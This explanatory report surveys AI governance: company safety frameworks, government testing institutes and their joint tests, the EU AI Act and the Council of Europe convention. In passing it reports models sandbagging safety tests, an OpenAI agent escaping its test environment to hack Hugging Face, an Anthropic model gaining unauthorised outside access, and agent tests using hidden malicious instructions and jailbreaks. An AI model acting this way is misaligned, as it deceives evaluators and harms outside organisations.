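Signing the Seoul commitments did not guarantee a good grade. Mistral signed on the first day but came last overall, behind two Chinese companies that never signed. Z.ai still had not published a framework two years after promising one, and the Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

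The institute is not a neutral judge, though, because it campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said its customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. That is a fair point about who controls a model after release, but it does not explain why Mistral missed a deadline it had accepted.

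A published framework shows outsiders what a company promises, but not whether staff ran the tests properly or whether a manager overruled them before a launch. The institute's survey covers a little more of what happens inside the companies, but they fill it in themselves. Journalists have sometimes found out things that the published policies don't reveal. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

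### Frameworks rewritten in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed manipulation of people from the framework, and said it would handle this through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

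The revision weakened some commitments, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also promised stronger requirements for showing that a risk has been sufficiently reduced. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But the review also found that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

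Google DeepMind widened its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. However, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Google had already written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

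Anthropic made the most disputed change. The first version of its policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

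In return, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on which part of the text one applies. It published the change and its reasons, as signatories must when their approach evolves. But the fourth point also commits them not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, with no exception for competition. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. The Future of Life Institute's experts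 asked Anthropic to reverse the change but gave its framework the best grade of the nine.

### The case for and against voluntary pledges

Wang and colleagues criticise voluntary measures but first describe their advantages. Companies can try different methods and pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble. They can also follow one approach across countries with different laws and politics, which matters for a pledge with signatories in Abu Dhabi, Beijing, Paris and San Francisco. The Midas Project gave companies low grades but still called the Seoul commitments "an extraordinary step forward".

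Because the commitments carry no penalties, a company can decline to sign, keep only some of its promises, or carry them out in a way that nobody can verify. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public pledge can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing.

Anthropic's explanation also supports the criticism that a promise to pause is hardest to keep in the situation it was made for, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. Anthropic wrote the first of these policies and still earns the highest grades. If competition led it to drop its promise to pause, a less cautious company seems unlikely to keep one.

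The best argument for the pledges is probably that legislators built on them. GovAI, a research institute, describes company frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the EU, some of which now require large developers to publish a framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its first, voluntary framework as the basis of its approach. The new framework's risk tiers include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the voluntary one 13 months earlier.

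## Government testing institutes and the shared scientific report

Company safety frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do, and companies mostly ran those tests themselves until late 2023. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Seven other countries and the EU later joined them in a network. By the end of 2025, both institutes and the network had dropped "safety" from their names, but all three were still working on tests.

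### From two institutes to a network

The British institute, launched around the Bletchley Park summit, was the world's first with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. eWeek reported that its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. The American institute sat inside NIST, the federal standards agency.

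The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after governments announced the idea in Seoul. Its *Mission statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had backed the plan in Seoul but did not join in their own right. Kenya, the only African member, had not been part of the Seoul group. China is not a member.

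The United States was the first chair. NIST listed three priorities for the San Francisco meeting: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The work on testing has produced the most detailed results.

### What the new names changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government also announced a new team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

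The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless maintained that its work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. His claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's original goal, which covered social harms. Kyle was right that the institute would keep testing for dangerous capabilities, and fraud is a harm people already suffer. But people denied loans by biased models can expect less from the institute than its first mandate suggested.

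The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. CAISI stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

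Carvao (2025) saw the change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, expected the institute's core mission to continue under a new name, with support from both parties. MacKenzie was right about the testing, which has since expanded. But CAISI's agreements with companies are now also meant to inform the government about how the United States stands in international AI competition, so Carvao has a point about the testing's purpose.

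The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members committed to the science of measurement, and the British AI minister linked this to public trust. The mission statement a year earlier had promised a new phase of cooperation "on AI safety". The new name changed the network's stated aims more than its daily work, since its joint tests had been about methods from the start. The United States also stayed involved. It attended a network meeting in July 2025, a month after Lutnick's announcement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

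### One model, three testers

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to see whether their scores would differ. Different scores for the same model would be a problem for a government relying on them. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the tests.

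They used two public benchmarks (sets of questions with a scoring method). GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that cannot be answered from the text, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

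F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (%) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to two differences in setup. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score almost matched the American one. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, and their margins of error did not overlap.

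The larger gap on the reading test, where the American score was 9.4 points above the British, came from deliberate differences in method, not from a mistake by either team. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The British approach is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what a determined user could get. If a company's capability threshold fell between two such scores, the choice of tester would decide whether stronger safeguards applied.

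The members acknowledged that the two benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to learn about the process. The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second joint test examined whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), presented in Paris in February 2025.

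*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). For some languages, members translated only part of the set.

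Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japan's own tests, jailbreaks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

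A third AI model also graded the answers, so that the institutes could compare its grades with those of human reviewers. The AI judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. These averages can obscure how many unacceptable answers the AI judge missed. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from one model, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. Across languages, the most common reason for disagreement was that an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the AI judge often accepted.

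Human reviewers were not fully reliable either. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and individuals changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Translation also caused problems. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. Canada's reviewers noted that one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

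Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers rather than from reviewers' subjective judgement. However, a model may answer differently because a translator changed the question.

### Testing agents

An AI agent plans its own steps and uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. The network published its third joint test, on agents, in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the test's two parts.

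Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless task led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. In a third group, the agent could leak sensitive information by simply doing what the user asked. For example, the user might ask it to post some tweets, one of which included a password.

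One model passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the other passed 23%. Those rates are much lower than in the earlier test of chat answers, but a failure did not always mean that the agent caused harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not use the tools properly. In English, execution failed in about 30% of harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and Seah and colleagues recommend measuring them separately.

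Agents also sometimes identified the situation as artificial. One agent complied with a request to create a fake identity but added that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have behaved differently with a real application form.

AI judges did worse here than with chat. They disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. When one task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the judges classed the request as harmless.

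Britain led the cybersecurity part of the third joint testing exercise. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference.

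Repeated attempts mattered more, because each model solved about half the exercises on the easier benchmark (49% for one model and 57% for the other) on some attempts but not others, so a single run could easily give a misleading result. UK AISI also reported that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

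Two accounts of one test result contradict each other. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse at higher temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), while Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The network did not name the models, so an outsider cannot repeat the test to find out which account is correct.

The first exercise is still the clearest comparison between testers. In the later two, members mostly divided the work, which let them cover more languages and settings but gave them fewer chances to check each other's scores.

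### Common guidance and its limits

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI lists in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much evaluators should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it.

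More detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that the first joint test had exposed. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but whether they should also keep prompts and settings the same depends on what they want to know. They should use the same prompt if they want to compare how well it works on different models. If they want to find out the most that each model can do, they may need to adapt the prompt to the model, and should record every change. The paper also recommends checking automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

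The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and assumes someone else has built them. It does not explain how to interpret results, and it leaves out red-teaming, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, and how much a model helps people carry out a task. Several company thresholds depend on these omitted subjects, for example whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The institutes have therefore agreed on the easier part of testing first. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the Paris Call of November 2026 includes a plan to build on the network.

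### Access by consent

Anyone can download an open model and test it, as the institutes did with Llama. To test a closed model, or any model before release, the institutes need the developer's cooperation. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

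On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before and after release, and evaluators from across the government can take part, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, when a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers have little idea whether it could have answered. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced unreleased models.

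That is deeper access than the Bletchley promises guaranteed, and companies gave it though no law required it. This suggests that a voluntary arrangement can work when developers see a benefit, such as expert testing they could not easily do themselves. Companies may also share sensitive material more readily with a body that cannot punish them.

Because testing depends on consent, a company can refuse to sign an agreement, and the developers most in need of outside testing may be the least willing. The agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so a company can learn of a serious weakness and release the model anyway. Executive Order 14409, signed a month later, also relies on companies to volunteer. The public learns little in either case. NIST gave the number of evaluations but not their findings, and did not say whether any developer had changed or delayed a model as a result.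 CAISI is industry's main contact and depends on companies' goodwill for the next test, which could make it harder for the centre to criticise them openly.

### The International AI Safety Report

The institutes produce their own evidence, while the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since the Bletchley summit, summarizes evidence from others. Governments nominate the report's advisory panel. The report does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it. However, a government can accept all of its findings without acting on them.

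The report's findings on risk management have become more specific with each edition. The interim edition of May 2024 concluded that no known technique could give strong assurance against harm from general-purpose AI. The January 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early might impose unnecessary rules, while waiting for firm proof might leave society unprotected. The February 2026 edition drew on more company practice and favoured combining several layers of safeguards because any single one might fail.

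The 2026 edition also contains evidence that some models had begun to "sandbag", or underperform during safety tests, according to *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). Better agreement between institutes would not solve that problem, because a sandbagging model could get the same misleadingly low score from all of them. Evaluators would have to find ways to bring out the hidden ability, and the network's guidance on getting the best performance from a model is only a start.

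Some critics would prefer a scientific body in which every country has a say, and the UN has since set up its own scientific panel. The Bengio report has a head start, with three editions in under two years, but its sponsors chose the participating countries and no treaty requires anyone to continue it.

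## The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Governments need a developer's consent to test its models, and the companies at Seoul set their own thresholds. In 2024, however, European institutions finished two texts meant to be binding: the EU's AI Act, a law, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty. By December 2026 EU officials had begun to enforce parts of the Act, but the convention had not taken effect.

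### Four levels of risk

The AI Act sorts AI systems mostly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, and a single bank could easily have systems at three of them.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it | Ban |
| High | Scoring a loan applicant's creditworthiness | Duties before and after release |
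| Limited | A chatbot that answers customers' questions | Disclosure |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

The AI Act bans nine practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet indiscriminately for faces to build a recognition database. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to search for a kidnapping victim.

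A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if its use is listed in the Act's third annex. The listed uses include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. A developer can argue that a listed system does only a narrow preparatory job and should be exempt from the high-risk duties, unless the system profiles people, as a loan scorer does.

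### What the developer and the bank owe the applicant

The Act places most obligations on the developer, which it calls the "provider". Before selling the loan scorer, the developer must set up a risk management process for the system's whole life, examine the training data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. It must design the system to keep logs and to let a person oversee and override it. It must also give the bank instructions that explain how accurate the scorer is and where it is unreliable. After the sale, the developer must monitor the system and report serious incidents to regulators.

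The developer must also confirm that the system meets all these requirements and register it in an EU database. For a credit-scoring system, the developer makes that assessment itself and needs no outside approval before banks use the system, so much depends on whether regulators check afterwards.

The bank must follow the instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the scorer, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that the scorer is being used on them. Before first use, the bank must also assess how the scorer could affect people's fundamental rights, a duty that applies to lenders but to few other private companies.

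Under the AI Act, an applicant the bank turns down can ask it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. She can also complain to a national regulator. The texts from Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul gave her neither right. The Act does not entitle her to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI.

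### Chatbots, deepfakes and marked content

Article 50 of the Act covers disclosure. It splits the work between developers and deployers:

- Developers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.
- Developers must mark AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits.
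- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and choose advertisements for them must post a clear notice. A bank's chatbot must identify itself as AI, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require it to explain anything about a loan.

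Hidden marks are technically harder to implement than notices, and the Commission has backed a voluntary code of practice on making AI-generated content transparent. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were reportedly on the first list of signatories. OpenAI combines signed metadata, which records where a file came from, with a watermark called SynthID, and now uses both for audio too. It plans to add text as standards mature. The legal duty already covers text, but only where marking is technically feasible.

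### General-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

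EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. Compute is therefore a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed, but in the EU exceeding the threshold immediately triggers a full set of duties. The developer must test the model, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

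These duties are broad, requiring companies to "assess and reduce systemic risks", for example, without specifying which tests to run. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. As under the Seoul commitments, each signatory writes a safety framework and decides in advance which risks it will accept. But every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. That requirement probably explains why manipulation reappeared in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators. Signatories also send a report on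 each model before release to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. They normally bring in independent evaluators, and they must report serious incidents within days.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

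Although Meta refused to sign the code, it must still show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised standards give a legal presumption of compliance. This makes the benefit of signing less certain. Even so, the code goes further than Seoul in one important way. Mistral missed the deadline for the framework it had promised there and faced no penalty, but if one of its models has systemic risk, it must now give a similar document to a regulator that can fine it.

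### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, delayed the duties for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and it was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It came into force six days before the first duties were due to apply.

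| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50; the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; the end of the grace period for marking content |
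| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The grace period for marking covered only the machine-readable marks that developers must add, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Developers who launched a system after that date had to mark its output from the first day, and deployers had no extra time for their notices and labels.

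The EU justified the longer delay partly by the late arrival of the harmonised standards that developers need. This is reasonable, since a small software company can hardly prove that its loan scorer is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gained time. She considers the high-risk duties excessive and wanted the EU to rewrite them. People who want stronger protection have a different reason to be unhappy, because the EU delayed the rules without improving the protection they offer.

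The Omnibus was partly a retreat, but it also added prohibitions. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it undid nothing already in force and counts two new bans, one on sexual images and one on child abuse material. The Commission counts them as a single ban.

The delay is the main effect for the loan applicant. In December 2026, EU law already regulates the model behind a chatbot, but the bank's duties for high-risk systems are still a year away. Even then, the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market, unless the developer significantly changes their design. A bank that buys its scorer in 2027 could keep using it for years under this exemption. Until the new duties start, the applicant has to rely on older law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people some rights to human review when a computer alone makes an important decision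 about them.

### The AI Office's first use of its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

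The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September. More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other, on copyright and transparency, went especially to developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training content. Developers that give misleading answers risk a fine.

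Two incidents that summer made questions about safety more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI case from a company's blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office asked both companies for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

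Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing on a model before the model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agent got out during a test. But that exemption is hard to apply to a hack of another company's systems. If it does apply, the AI Office has little power over models when their developers know least about them.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also described the Act as "fully enforced", which was wrong because the EU had postponed the high-risk duties in July. As far as is publicly known, the AI Office had gone no further than requesting information by early December.

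National authorities, who will supervise most high-risk systems, are less prepared. Each of the EU's 27 members had until August 2025 to set up a single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission that they had one, according to a report citing a European Parliament briefing. The postponement gives the other 19 more time to catch up before they have to handle complaints about high-risk systems, such as those used in lending decisions.

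### What the convention asks of states

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The organisation's 46 member states drafted it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Mexico.

A state that joins the Council of Europe convention must ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. The convention sets out principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and lets each state choose the laws that put them into practice (Council of Europe, 2024).

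The convention requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risk of harm to human rights. The measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely, and should apply repeatedly over a system's life. They should include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each state must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but the convention itself bans no uses.

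The provisions on remedies come closest to what the loan applicant needs. A state should ensure that people affected by an AI-based decision can get enough information to contest it and can complain to a competent authority. However, it must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in keeping with its own legal system, so a country that offers few remedies now may not have to add many.

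Each state's choice determines whether the bank has any duties under the convention. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state can either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, includes these declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose other measures and has not specified them. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so the convention adds little for an applicant in Paris or Warsaw.

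States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

Each state that joins the convention appoints its own independent body to oversee compliance. The state must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but the convention provides for no court or penalties, and states are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

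### HUDERIA, the assessment method

The convention gives little practical detail on how to carry out its risk assessment, so the Council of Europe developed HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the assessment into four parts, which an organisation may reorder or use separately.

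A bank would begin with a context-based risk analysis. It would write down what the loan scorer is for, what data it uses and who could suffer from it, then look for features that make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in local lending. It would grade each possible harm on four variables:

- scale, or how serious the harm is
- scope, which includes how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are
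- reversibility
- probability

The first three make up severity. Mistakenly refusing someone a small overdraft is easy to put right, but a wrong decision that makes a family lose its home is not, even if it happens less often. This first grading determines how much further work the bank does. The bank might stop there for a low-risk system. It might also conclude that AI is the wrong tool for the job.

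Next, the bank would consult people the scorer may affect, such as customers from districts with few past loans, and use what they say to assess the harms more fully. Finally, it would plan how to reduce the harms and how people could get a remedy. For a biased recruitment system, Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool* gives adjusting the algorithm or adding human controls as examples. The bank would repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings changed.

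HUDERIA differs from company safety frameworks mainly in its attention to the people affected, whereas company frameworks start from a model's abilities. But it is optional, even for states that ratify the convention, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as a guide to interpreting the treaty.

### Signatures, ratifications and the charge of weakness

Twenty states and the EU had signed the convention by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention takes effect just over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

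None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the convention separately. Of the Council of Europe's 19 other members, 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The number of ratifications is therefore low mainly because governments that signed the convention have not ratified it, rather than because few were willing to sign.

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the draft convention was so general and declarative that countries would apply it differently. The declarations from Norway and Ukraine support this warning. The most serious flaw is that the treaty lets each state decide how far to regulate private companies, which build most AI and make many of the decisions that affect people.

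The defence of the convention is that a stricter text would have had fewer members. Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) reports that Jasper Finke emphasised the convention's global approach at a discussion in May 2025. Five states outside the Council of Europe have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. They could not have joined the AI Act, because it is an EU regulation, and it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a treaty that contained the Act's duties for private companies. The convention also sets a minimum, so states can give people stronger protection.

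The five have not ratified the convention, which weakens that argument. Wahl's tally in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* shows that all of them signed within the convention's first year. Every new signatory since then has been a Council of Europe member. The United States signed under Biden, and ratification looks unlikely under Trump, who revoked Biden's AI order. So far, flexibility has made the text vaguer without binding the wider group of states that was supposed to justify it.

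The delay also prevents some countries from joining. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped draft the convention can sign it now. Others, such as India, Brazil and Kenya, would need an invitation, which the Council of Europe can issue only once the convention is in force and all its parties agree.

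## Technical standards

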